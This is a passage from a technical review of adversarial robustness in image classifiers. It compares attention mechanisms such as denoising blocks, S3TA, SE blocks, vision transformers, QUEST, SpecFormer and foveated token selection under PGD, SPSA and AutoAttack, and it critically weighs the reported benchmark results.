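Training used only attacked images, generated with 30 steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Even without the blocks, training took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs. In both training and testing, the attacker picked a wrong class at random and tried to make the network predict it.

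| Test images | Plain ResNet-152 | With denoising blocks | Gain, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 62.32% | 65.30% | 2.98 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.5% | 55.7% | 3.2 |
| PGD, 2,000 steps | 39.2% | 42.6% | 3.4 |

Most of the robustness came from adversarial training, since the plain network already kept 52.5% accuracy under the 10-step attack. The denoising blocks raised accuracy by about three points on both clean and attacked images. The 2,000-step attack lowered accuracy by 23.1 points in the plain network and 22.7 in the denoising network, so the blocks barely reduced the drop.

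With ordinary training on clean images, the blocks barely changed accuracy (79.08% with them, 78.91% without). Perhaps they mainly help a network learn from attacked images, which is a harder task, and do less to filter out the attack at test time. Xie and colleagues show feature maps that look cleaner after the averaging step, but they found no good way to compare noise between networks.

### Is it the attention or the averaging?

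Xie and colleagues also replaced the attention in their blocks with simpler filters. A 3 × 3 mean filter gives each location and its neighbours equal weight for every image, so it isn't attention. A median filter takes the middle value of the same neighbourhood. A bilateral filter computes its weights from the features, as the non-local version does, but only within the neighbourhood. As controls, they used a "null" block containing only the 1 × 1 convolution and the shortcut, and a network with four extra ordinary residual blocks.

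Under direct PGD attacks of up to 100 steps, every filter, including the plain mean filter, beat both controls. The null block has as many parameters as the mean-filter block, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. The non-local version with softmax did best, but it only marginally outperformed a version without softmax.

The results were different for attacks prepared without access to the network. Here Xie and colleagues used the five best attack programs from a 2017 competition, with a budget of 32/255, and counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all five:

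| Blocks added to ResNet-152 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43.1% |
| Four null blocks | 44.1% |
| Four blocks with a local filter (mean, median or bilateral) | 43.6% to 44.4% |
| Four non-local blocks without softmax | 46.2% |
| Four non-local blocks with softmax | 46.4% |
| Non-local blocks with softmax after every residual block | 49.5% |

Local filters were no better than the null block in this test, while non-local blocks added about two points. Unlike the mean filter, non-local blocks reach across the whole image and use weights that depend on the input. The bilateral filter also has input-dependent weights but did not clearly help, so the longer reach may matter more. None of the variants averaged the whole feature map with equal weights, which would have tested this directly.

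The averaging also depends on the rest of the block. When Xie and colleagues removed the 1 × 1 convolution, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 55.7% to 52.1%, slightly below that of the plain network. When they removed the shortcut, training failed.

### Sequential attention

S3TA, the model in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, applies attention to the same image several times in a row. A modified ResNet-152 processes the image once and produces a 28 × 28 grid of locations. At each location, 32 channels serve as the key and the other 2,016 as the value. The model also attaches a fixed position code to both, because summing over locations would otherwise erase the position information.

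An LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step, then controls a loop. With $h_{t-1}$ for its state after the previous step, one pass through the loop is

$$q_t = Q(h_{t-1}), \qquad a_{t,i} = \text{softmax}_i(q_t \cdot k_i), \qquad r_t = \sum_i a_{t,i}\,v_i, \qquad h_t = \text{LSTM}(h_{t-1}, r_t)$$

At each step, a small network $Q$ turns the LSTM's state into a query. Comparing the query with the keys gives an attention map over the 784 locations, and the answer, $r_t$, is the sum of the values weighted by this map. The LSTM then uses the answer to update its state. S3TA uses four queries at each step, each with its own map. After the last step, another small network computes the class from the state.

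The queries here come from the information the LSTM has received so far, whereas in self-attention they come from the image. The first queries are therefore the same for every image, so a model with two steps can adapt only once its attention to what it has received.

The experimenters followed Xie and colleagues' training procedure on ImageNet, with the same budget of 16/255 and random target classes. They trained some networks with 10 PGD steps and others with 30:

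| Network | PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 1,000-step random-target PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 10 | 70.66% | 29.5% |
| S3TA, 2 attention steps | 10 | 72.30% | 33.97% |
| S3TA, 4 attention steps | 10 | 72.48% | 37.99% |
| S3TA, 8 attention steps | 10 | 72.14% | 38.48% |
| S3TA, 16 attention steps | 10 | 72.54% | 38.70% |
| ResNet-152 | 30 | 63.62% | 36.18% |
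| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 30 | 66.02% | 43.39% |
| S3TA, 16 attention steps | 30 | 64.55% | 46.11% |

Attention did much better here than in the denoising blocks. With 10-step training, S3TA gained 9.2 points under attack and only 1.9 on clean images, so better general accuracy can't explain most of the gain under attack. It also beat the plain network trained with 30 steps, on clean images and under attack.

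The paper describes a "computational race" in which more attention steps defend against stronger attacks. But four steps already give 8.5 of the 9.2 points gained with 16.

S3TA with 30-step training gains about 10 points over the plain ResNet-152 in this comparison, which kept 36.18% accuracy under 1,000 attack steps. The gain is about 7 points over Xie and colleagues' stronger plain ResNet-152, which kept 39.2% under 2,000 steps.

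S3TA also differs from a standard ResNet-152 in more than its attention. It has an LSTM, and its last feature map has 28 × 28 locations instead of 7 × 7. Comparing S3TA with a version that has the same grid and LSTM but weights every location equally would show how much the attention contributes.

### Stronger attacks on S3TA

A random target makes the attacker's job harder. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a randomly chosen one usually looks nothing like the object in the photograph. An attacker who only wants an error can aim for the easiest class, such as a similar breed of dog. The experimenters preferred random targets because confusing two breeds makes for a less meaningful comparison. But robust accuracy normally counts every error, and by that standard the networks do far worse. These are the results for untargeted PGD with 200 steps:

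| Network | Budget 4/255 | Budget 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 39.7% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| LLR | 47.0% | 6.1% |
| S3TA, 16 attention steps, 30-step training | 46.75% | 9.8% |

At a budget of 16/255, S3TA's accuracy is only 9.8%, compared with 46% with random targets. That is still the best of the four, but too low to be of much use. At 4/255, S3TA leads the plain network by 7 points, but LLR does equally well without an attention layer, using a training method that makes the loss behave more linearly around each image.

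The experimenters also checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that uses no gradients from the network. It makes two copies of the image, adds a random pattern of tiny changes to one, subtracts the same pattern from the other, and compares their losses. Repeating this with thousands of patterns gives an estimate of the gradient. On 1,000 images with random targets, accuracy under SPSA was 59.6% for S3TA, 61.9% for the plain network, and 63.7% for the denoising network.

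SPSA did much less damage to S3TA than PGD did, but it should have done more if masked gradients had been protecting the model. However, SPSA produced the target class on only 1.9% of images, so it may have been too weak to expose masking. Plots of the loss around an image were smooth, which is slight further evidence against masking.

PGD was a stronger attack when it used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each pixel. After 250 steps, still with random targets, S3TA's accuracy was 36.83% under Adam, compared with 46.65% under ordinary PGD. The plain network's accuracy was 26.38%, compared with 37.56%. Ordinary PGD had therefore overstated the robustness of both networks by about ten points, although S3TA remained more accurate. Restarting PGD from 100 random points lowered S3TA's accuracy by only about one point.

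According to a footnote, PGD is not necessarily the best attack on a sequential model, and the experimenters used it with many steps for lack of a better one. A natural next test would be an attack that also targets the attention scores at every step of the loop. The figures date from 2019, before AutoAttack, which is now the minimum standard.

### Readable adversarial images and distracted attention

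Some of the attacks on S3TA produced shapes that people can recognise. In one test, the experimenters altered a photograph of a wallet over 250 steps to make two networks classify it as a beaver. The image that fooled the plain ResNet-152 had no visible structure, but the one that fooled S3TA contained a beaver's head. Other attacks on S3TA produced a camel's head in the bark of a tree and a snake on the ground. Any recognisable features in the plain network's images were mostly disconnected fragments.

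The paper suggests that attention pools information from large parts of the image, so the gradients that guide the attacker also spread across it. The shapes tended to appear where they could build on features already in the photograph.

Many successful attacks on S3TA left no visible structure, and the shapes were much more common halfway through training than at the end. The shapes appear in the perturbation, not in the attention weights, so they are no evidence that the weights explain a prediction. At best they suggest that S3TA's decisions depend on larger shapes than the plain network's do. The paper also raises the question of whether a perturbation is still adversarial once the image resembles the target class, which is a fair question at a budget as large as 16/255.

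Attacks can also move S3TA's attention. In the "bloodhound" example from the previous section, some heads shifted to a group of branches while others stayed on the main object. This is a single illustrated case, with no count of how often attention moves and no test of whether restoring the clean attention maps would restore the correct class.

### SE blocks: three studies that disagree

SE blocks need much less computation than S3TA and only reweight channels. On unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, S3TA did better than the plain and denoising networks, but a ResNet with SE blocks did better still. The evidence on how SE blocks perform under deliberate attack is contradictory.

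Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, added SE blocks to a very large residual network and trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10. They tested it with 20 steps of PGD and with 40 steps of CW, an attack that uses a different loss, both at 8/255:

| Version | Reduction ratio $r$ | Clean accuracy | PGD | CW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No SE | – | 85.47% | 57.49% | 55.07% |
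| Plain SE | 16 | 84.56% | 56.87% | 54.52% |
| SE with added shortcut | 16 | 85.75% | 57.86% | 55.95% |
| SE with added shortcut | 64 | 85.61% | 57.77% | 56.05% |

Plain SE lowered all three accuracies. Huang and colleagues suspected that it suppresses or amplifies some channels too much, so they added a shortcut around the SE block. If $s_c$ is the gate for channel $c$, the change is

$$F'_c = s_c F_c \qquad \longrightarrow \qquad F'_c = F_c + s_c F_c = (1 + s_c)\,F_c$$

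The multiplier now lies between 1 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1. With gates of 0.05 and 0.95, plain SE scales the second channel 19 times as much as the first, but with the shortcut the ratio is only 1.86. An attacker also gains less by changing a gate. Raising the first gate from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles that channel's output under plain SE but increases it by less than 5% with the shortcut.

The differences are small. Without SE, the standard deviation between runs was 0.21 points under PGD and 0.10 under CW. The 0.62-point loss from plain SE under PGD is therefore probably real, but the 0.37-point gain from the version with the shortcut is less certain. The 0.88-point gain under CW is clearer.

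*Robust Principles* reaches the opposite conclusion about plain SE. On ImageNet, adding SE blocks with a reduction ratio of 4 to ResNet-50 raised clean accuracy from 56.05% to 57.83% and accuracy under 10-step PGD at 4/255 from 30.59% to 32.64%.

The SE blocks made that network bigger, but size doesn't seem to explain the gain. In *RobArch*, an earlier study by the same group, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that simply inserting the blocks adds 2.17 million parameters. They then narrowed the layers of an improved ResNet-50 to make room for SE, keeping the total at about 26 million. Accuracy under the same attack still rose from 34.86% to 36.61%.

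*Robust Principles* repeats nearly the same step with three training runs per network and gives results for several budgets:

| Test images | Without SE | With SE | Gain, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 58.00% | 60.22% | 2.22 |
| PGD, 2/255 | 46.59% | 48.95% | 2.36 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 34.90% | 36.43% | 1.53 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 15.85% | 16.43% | 0.58 |

The gain at 4/255 is several times the standard deviation between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gain shrinks as the attack gets stronger, and at the two larger budgets it is smaller than the gain on clean images. Here too, the module seems to improve accuracy in general more than it limits the damage from an attack.

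In the third study, *EasyRobust*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained many architectures on ImageNet and tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255. Adding SE to ResNet-50 raised clean accuracy from 65.1% to 66.68% but lowered robust accuracy from 34.90% to 33.56%. For ResNet-101, clean accuracy rose from 69.51% to 71.11% but robust accuracy fell from 41.04% to 37.18%.

AutoAttack ran on 5,000 images, which gives each robust accuracy a sampling error of about 0.7 points. The choice of images could partly explain the loss of 1.34 points for ResNet-50, but the loss of 3.86 points for ResNet-101 is too large for sampling error. Differences between training runs are harder to rule out, because Mao and colleagues give one result per network. *Robust Principles* lists a robust accuracy of 39.78% for an adversarially trained ResNet-101 without SE under the same attack, so two training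 recipes for the same network can produce accuracies more than a point apart.

### What could explain the disagreement

The studies differ in almost everything that could matter:

| Study | Data and network | Ratio $r$ | Training | Attack | Change in clean accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 265 million parameters | 16 | TRADES | PGD, 20 steps | −0.91 | −0.62 |
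| *Robust Principles* | CIFAR-10, 27 million parameters | 16 | Standard | AutoAttack | +1.15 | +0.51 |
| *Robust Principles* | CIFAR-10, 27 million parameters | 4 | Standard | AutoAttack | +2.93 | +0.75 |
| *Robust Principles* | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4 | Fast | PGD, 10 steps | +1.78 | +2.05 |
| Mao and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Not listed | Standard | AutoAttack | +1.58 | −1.34 |
| Mao and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-101 | Not listed | Standard | AutoAttack | +1.60 | −3.86 |

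TRADES is a form of adversarial training whose loss balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. Fast training replaces PGD with a single FGSM step and takes only 15 passes through the data.

*Robust Principles* attributes the loss of robustness that Huang and colleagues found with plain SE to the reduction ratio, because they tested only $r = 16$. Its own experiments on CIFAR-10 support this only in part. Robust accuracy was 48.38% without SE. With SE, it fell steadily as the ratio rose, from 49.14% at $r = 2$ to 47.44% at $r = 64$. But at $r = 16$ it was 48.89%, a small gain at the same ratio where Huang and colleagues had found a loss. The ratio matters, but something else must also differ between the two studies, perhaps the training loss or the size of the network.

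The position of the SE block doesn't explain the conflict either. *Robust Principles* puts it right after the 3 × 3 convolution in each residual block. Huang and colleagues also tried this position at $r = 16$, and robust accuracy under PGD still fell by 0.39 points.

The difference in attacks is the most obvious possible explanation for the conflicting results on ImageNet. SE alone showed gains under 10-step PGD and losses under AutoAttack, as one would expect if SE partly masks gradients. On CIFAR-10, though, the gain at $r = 4$ was about the same under AutoAttack (0.75 points) as under 20-step PGD (0.88 points), so there is no sign of masking there.

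Fast training is another possible explanation. Peng and colleagues trained three of their networks with both the fast and the standard method, and the networks ranked in the same order of robustness each time. But those networks differed in several components at once, so the comparison doesn't show that the gain from SE would hold under standard training.

SE blocks are compatible with good robustness. In Mao and colleagues' tests, EfficientNet-B3, which includes SE blocks, reached 41.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, well above ResNet-50.

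The test that needs the least compute would be to run AutoAttack on the ImageNet networks from *Robust Principles*, with and without SE. If the gain disappears, the attack was the reason; otherwise, the next step is to train ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with Mao and colleagues' recipe in four versions: without SE, with SE at ratios of 4 and 16, and with the added shortcut. All versions need the same number of parameters, and each needs at least three runs. A fifth version, with the same gates for every image, would show whether any effect comes from attention.

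Until someone does this, SE is a poor first choice for improving robustness. In *Robust Principles*, replacing ReLU with the smoother SiLU raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 3.48 points without adding parameters, compared with 2.05 points for SE under the same PGD attack. Changes to the training can help much more. On CIFAR-10, a longer training recipe with a million generated images raised one wide residual network's AutoAttack accuracy from 48.45% to 61.66%.

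## Using self-attention in place of convolution

The networks in the previous section added attention to their convolutional layers. A vision transformer instead drops most of the convolution and combines image patches through self-attention. In 2021, two research groups reported that this made image classifiers considerably more robust. Others have since repeated the comparison under fairer conditions, and several teams have changed the attention formula to try to improve robustness further.

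### Matching the two kinds of network

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argue that the early comparisons had two faults. These comparisons set ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, against ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million. The networks were also trained on different datasets, for different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data) and with different augmentation (random changes to the training images). Any of these differences could affect robustness.

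Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters. They trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone, and ResNet-50 reached 76.9% clean accuracy and DeiT-S 76.8%. Then they exchanged parts of the training recipes to see which differences mattered.

### A tie under attack

With ordinary training, the transformer DeiT-S was slightly more robust than the convolutional ResNet-50, but the difference was measurable only with a tiny perturbation budget. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At 4/255, both had 0% accuracy.

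Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially, using one attack step and a budget of 4/255. The first attempt failed for DeiT-S, which kept only about 4% accuracy under five steps of PGD. Heavy augmentation combined with the attack had made the training images too hard. When the augmentation started weak and grew over the first ten epochs, that figure rose to 44%. These are the final results at 4/255:

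| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

ResNet-50 with its usual ReLU is nine points behind under AutoAttack. GELU, the standard activation in transformers, is smooth, without ReLU's kink at zero, and switching to it closes the gap. This fits the result in *Robust Principles*, where another smooth activation improved ResNet-50 more than SE blocks did.

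The two networks still needed different training recipes for a fair comparison. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW, the optimiser that DeiT-S uses. DeiT-S trained with ResNet-50's recipe lost 6.6 points of accuracy on clean images and 8.4 points under PGD attack.

The result was similar for at least one kind of patch attack. The Texture Patch Attack covers up to 10% of the image with four patches drawn from a fixed dictionary of textures. Against networks without adversarial training, it left DeiT-S with 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 19.7%. But DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another. ResNet-50 reached 49.1% when also trained with CutMix, and 52.4% with further random distortions. This attack doesn't try to capture attention, so the result is little evidence about patches that do. DeiT-S was weaker than ResNet-50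 against those patches in Fu and colleagues' tests.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) suggests a theoretical reason why self-attention might add little after adversarial training. It analyses a simplified transformer whose input has one informative token among noisy ones. With small training perturbations, the attention layer learns to pick out the informative token. With moderate ones, the perturbations cancel the difference between signal and noise in the updates to the queries and keys, so the attention weights stay nearly uniform and the network behaves like a linear model. It can still classify robustly, but attention no longer picks out the informative token. One could check whether this happens in a network like DeiT-S by measuring how evenly its trained layers spread their attention weights.

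### An advantage on corrupted and unusual images

The transformer's lead was harder to remove in tests without adversarial attacks. Bai and colleagues used three test sets: ImageNet-C, which applies common corruptions to images; Stylized-ImageNet, which destroys objects' texture but keeps their shape; and ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult real photographs. ImageNet-C is scored by mean corruption error, where lower is better.

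| Network and recipe | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the best training recipe for ResNet-50 closed 5.6 points of its 9.9-point gap with DeiT-S on ImageNet-C and 2.5 points of the 4.7-point gap on Stylized-ImageNet, even though this version had slightly lower clean accuracy than DeiT-S. The training recipe therefore matters more than they implied when they concluded that it is not the key to the difference.

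ImageNet-A, where transformers' lead looks largest, is a poor test for comparing them with a ResNet-50. Mao and colleagues note that it consists of images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Another ResNet-50 is likely to repeat many of those errors, while a transformer is at no such disadvantage because its own errors weren't used to select the images.

Two further experiments investigated the cause. The first was distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the class probabilities of another (the teacher). A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S had an error of 54.2 on ImageNet-C, much worse than its teacher's 48.0. A DeiT-S taught by ResNet-50 had an error of 49.3, much better than its teacher's 55.6. Distillation therefore did not transfer the advantage of the DeiT-S architecture to the ResNet-50.

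The second experiment tested a hybrid of about 21 million parameters, in which a small transformer took the features of a small ResNet as input. All networks in this test used DeiT-S's training recipe. The hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet. Its transformer blocks closed about half of the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on Stylized-ImageNet, but only a seventh of it on ImageNet-A.

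Bai and colleagues attribute the advantage to "self-attention-like architectures". Their experiments support a slightly weaker claim, that the advantage comes from some part of the transformer's design. Besides self-attention, a transformer block contains layer normalization and a small network applied to each token, and the transformer also divides the image into large patches. Isolating the effect of self-attention would require replacing it with a convolution and leaving the rest of the transformer unchanged.

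In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), two of the same researchers, Bai and Xie, questioned the attribution. They and their colleagues applied other features of transformer design to convolutional networks by cutting the input into patches, enlarging the filters, and removing some activation and normalization layers. Without attention, these networks were as robust as transformers on such images, or more so. So the 2021 result holds for DeiT-S against ResNet-50, but it is weak evidence that self-attention was responsible.

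DeiT-S still outperformed ResNet-50 after longer training. After 300 epochs, it led by 10.4 points on ImageNet-A, 7.5 on ImageNet-C and 5.6 on Stylized-ImageNet, although its clean accuracy was also 1.8 points higher. Its lead over ResNet-101, which has similar clean accuracy and about twice as many parameters as DeiT-S, was 1.6, 3.0 and 3.2 points on the same benchmarks, respectively.

Training data can matter more than architecture. In Mao and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 trained on both stylised and ordinary images scored 59.37% on Stylized-ImageNet, while the best transformer in the same list scored 24.84%. The ResNet-50 was trained on the same disturbance used in the test, so its score does not show general robustness. But an engineer who knows which disturbance to expect can gain far more by training on it than by changing the architecture.

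### Larger transformers and longer recipes

Adversarially trained transformers hold the top five places in the ranking that Mao and colleagues published in 2025. These are some of its entries, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Network | Type | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 75.05% | 47.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 70.64% | 43.04% |
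| EfficientNet-B3 | Convolutional | 67.65% | 41.72% |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 69.51% | 41.04% |
| ViT-S/16 | Transformer | 66.43% | 39.20% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 65.10% | 34.90% |

ViT-S/16, which has the same architecture as DeiT-S, leads ResNet-50 by 4.3 points. Bai and colleagues found a tie, but here the transformers and convolutional networks again had different training recipes. The basic recipe for the transformers ran for 300 epochs, with heavy augmentation, label smoothing and averaging of the network's parameters over time. The convolutional networks trained for 90 epochs with little more than random cropping and flipping.

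The ranking shows how much the training recipe can affect robust accuracy. It also lists Bai and colleagues' transformer, at 35.50%. Mao and colleagues' version of the same architecture scores 3.7 points higher, a difference nearly as large as the gap between ViT-S/16 and ResNet-50.

Swin-B, which restricts attention to windows within the image, has a much clearer lead. But it is also far larger than ResNet-50, and Mao and colleagues trained none of their convolutional networks with the transformers' recipe. The table is therefore a good reason to consider a robust Swin-B as a starting point, but it can't show that self-attention made Swin-B robust.

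The ranking is also limited to older networks. Mao and colleagues list papers from 2023 conferences as work they had yet to add. Current standings are on RobustBench, the public leaderboard from which they took their test images.

### QUEST and Elliptical attention

If self-attention is no more robust than convolution by default, a better formula might make it so. Two proposals change how the layer scores a token. In standard attention, the score is a dot product, which depends on the lengths of the query and the key as well as the angle $\theta_j$ between them:

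$$q\cdot k_j = \|q\|\,\|k_j\|\cos\theta_j$$

A query's length scales all of its scores equally and so controls how concentrated the weights are, whereas a key's length changes only its own token's score. Suppose two keys of lengths 1 and 3 lie at the same angle to a query of length 4, with a cosine of 0.5. Without the usual scaling, their scores are 2 and 6, and the longer key gets 55 times the weight of the shorter one. The longer key would have a similar advantage with every other query that points in roughly the same direction as it does.

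Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, removed this advantage by scaling every key to length 1:

$$a_j = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(q\cdot \frac{k_j}{\|k_j\|}\right) = \text{softmax}_j\big(\|q\|\cos\theta_j\big)$$

In the example, both tokens now score 2 and get equal weights. The queries keep their lengths, so each token's attention can still be concentrated or spread out.

Govindarajan and colleagues were concerned that standard attention is vulnerable to shortcuts in the training data. If a token helps early in training, its key grows longer and attracts more attention. The other tokens then get smaller gradients, and the network may never learn to use them. To test this, they built a small artificial task in which about half the examples contained a shortcut. Networks with standard attention often lengthened the shortcut's key and failed to learn the general rule. Networks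 with QUEST learned it in 58% of training runs across many settings, more often than networks with the other attention formulas.

The change also limits how much attention a single patch can capture. A score can't exceed the length of the query, however the attacker alters the key. If a query has length 5 and the other 195 patches score 0, one patch can get at most 43% of the weight. This protection weakens as queries get longer, and the formula doesn't limit their length. Govindarajan and colleagues tested perturbations of the whole image but not of individual patches, so the effect on capture has yet to be measured.

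Elliptical attention, which Nielsen and colleagues proposed in 2024, leaves the lengths alone and changes how much each feature counts. As Govindarajan and colleagues describe it, the weights are

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,M K^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $M$ is a diagonal matrix with one multiplier per feature. In standard attention, every feature of a query and key has the same multiplier. Here, a disturbance in a feature with a small multiplier barely changes the score, while one in a feature with a large multiplier changes it more. The benefit depends on whether the disturbance falls on the right features.

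The two changes can be combined. Govindarajan and colleagues tested all four versions in ViT-Tiny, without adversarial training. The budget was 1/255 for PGD and AutoAttack and 0.1 for SPSA, the attack that estimates gradients from random changes:

| Attention | Clean accuracy | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 72.50% | 43.65% | 47.17% | 26.57% |
| QUEST | 73.33% | 45.26% | 50.70% | 27.29% |
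| Elliptical | 71.53% | 46.30% | 57.96% | 27.35% |
| Elliptical and QUEST | 72.48% | 47.25% | 59.15% | 28.54% |

Elliptical attention gains almost 11 points under SPSA but less than one under AutoAttack. The SPSA column is less trustworthy. SPSA's perturbation budget of 0.1 is about 25 times larger than AutoAttack's, so the true robust accuracy at 0.1 can't be higher than the accuracy in the AutoAttack column, and SPSA evidently missed most of the successful perturbations. Under AutoAttack, none of the three changes gains more than two points.

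In ViT-Tiny, QUEST improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.72 points, slightly less than its 0.83-point gain on clean images. The larger ViT-S gives better evidence that QUEST improves robustness, since accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 38.22% to 40.98% while clean accuracy rose only from 79.6% to 80.2%.

On common corruptions, QUEST lowered ViT-S's error from 44.8 to 43.2. In ViT-L, with a stronger training recipe, the error fell only from 32.5 to 32.3. Stable training may be a more practical benefit. With one common recipe, ViT-B and ViT-L crashed under standard attention but trained normally with QUEST. An engineer with that problem could adopt QUEST for its stability alone, even if it adds little robustness.

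### SpecFormer's penalty on the weight matrices

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, left the attention formula as it was and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_{\text{layers, heads}} \Big[\sigma_{\max}^2(W_Q) + \sigma_{\max}^2(W_K) + \sigma_{\max}^2(W_V)\Big]$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is a matrix's largest singular value. The penalty follows from a Lipschitz bound on the attention layer. A change in the input reaches the output through both the scores and the values. The penalty limits both effects, because smaller query and key matrices make the scores less sensitive to the change, and a smaller value matrix reduces how much of it passes through the values.

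Computing singular values exactly at every training step would be slow. Hu and colleagues estimate them by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction the matrix stretches most. One repetition per step is enough because the matrices change little between steps. They measured training to take 1.5 times as long as usual, or 2.5 times as long with adversarial training.

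The results with ordinary training again depend on the attack. For ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, accuracy rose from 31.88% to 52.91% under two-step PGD, but only from 9.12% to 10.39% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy rose from 92.97% to 96.51%, a larger gain than under AutoAttack.

Hu and colleagues also combined the penalty with adversarial training, at the usual budget of 8/255. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack for their three larger networks:

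| Network | CIFAR-10: standard | CIFAR-10: SpecFormer | CIFAR-100: standard | CIFAR-100: SpecFormer | Imagenette: standard | Imagenette: SpecFormer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 48.27% | 48.80% | 26.14% | 22.80% | 64.40% | 62.00% |
| DeiT-S | 47.34% | 47.97% | 25.13% | 25.48% | 65.60% | 65.80% |
| ConViT-S | 35.21% | 36.85% | 12.34% | 14.16% | 60.20% | 65.40% |

Imagenette is a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. SpecFormer does better in seven of nine comparisons, and its average gain across all nine is half a point. The largest gains are in ConViT-S, the least robust of the three networks, while ViT-B loses more than three points on CIFAR-100. With one figure per network, a small benefit is hard to distinguish from variation between runs.

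The figures for the smaller networks contain an error. An adversarially trained ViT-S with the penalty reportedly kept 47.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but only 31.90% under 20 steps of PGD. AutoAttack should be the stronger attack, and if both attacks used the same budget, the true robust accuracy is at most 31.90%. By the PGD figures, the penalty lowered this network's accuracy from 35.49% to 31.90%.

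### Foveation-guided token selection

The human eye sees sharply only at the point where it is looking. Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, imitate this in two steps. Small convolutions first mix each token with its neighbours at three scales, and the queries, keys and values come from the mixture. Then a linear layer computes two numbers, $\ell_{i,0}$ and $\ell_{i,1}$, from each token's query, and the token takes part in the block only if the first is larger:

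$$g_i = \begin{cases}1 & \ell_{i,0} > \ell_{i,1}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad x_i' = \begin{cases}\text{Block}(\{x_j : g_j = 1\})_i & g_i = 1\\ x_i & g_i = 0\end{cases}$$

The aim is to stop irrelevant tokens from influencing the others. A token that one block skips passes unchanged to the next block, which can select it. An extra loss term keeps the share of selected tokens near a chosen target.

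Akkaya and colleagues trained on 100 ImageNet classes, three times per network and without adversarial training. They compared their design with DeiT-S. The last three columns are attacks with a budget of 8/255. APGD is the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack, FFGSM is a single step from a random start, and MIFGSM is a multi-step attack with momentum:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Common corruptions | APGD, 10 steps | FFGSM, 1 step | MIFGSM, 10 steps |
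| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-S | 80.9% | 56.0% | 8.9% | 21.9% | 0.9% |
| New design, all tokens | 84.5% | 62.9% | 7.1% | 34.7% | 2.5% |
| New design, target 50% | 81.9% | 57.8% | 15.2% | 24.9% | 3.1% |
| New design, target 20% | 75.4% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 32.0% | 16.6% |

The version that selects all tokens shows the effect of the convolutions alone. It has the best clean accuracy and is almost seven points better than DeiT-S on corrupted images. Selecting fewer tokens lowers accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. This result is surprising given the 2021 claim about self-attention, since here a transformer became more robust to corruption when it was given more convolution. The benefit of selection is speed. At a target of 50%, the network needs about a third less arithmetic than DeiT-S and is still slightly more accurate.

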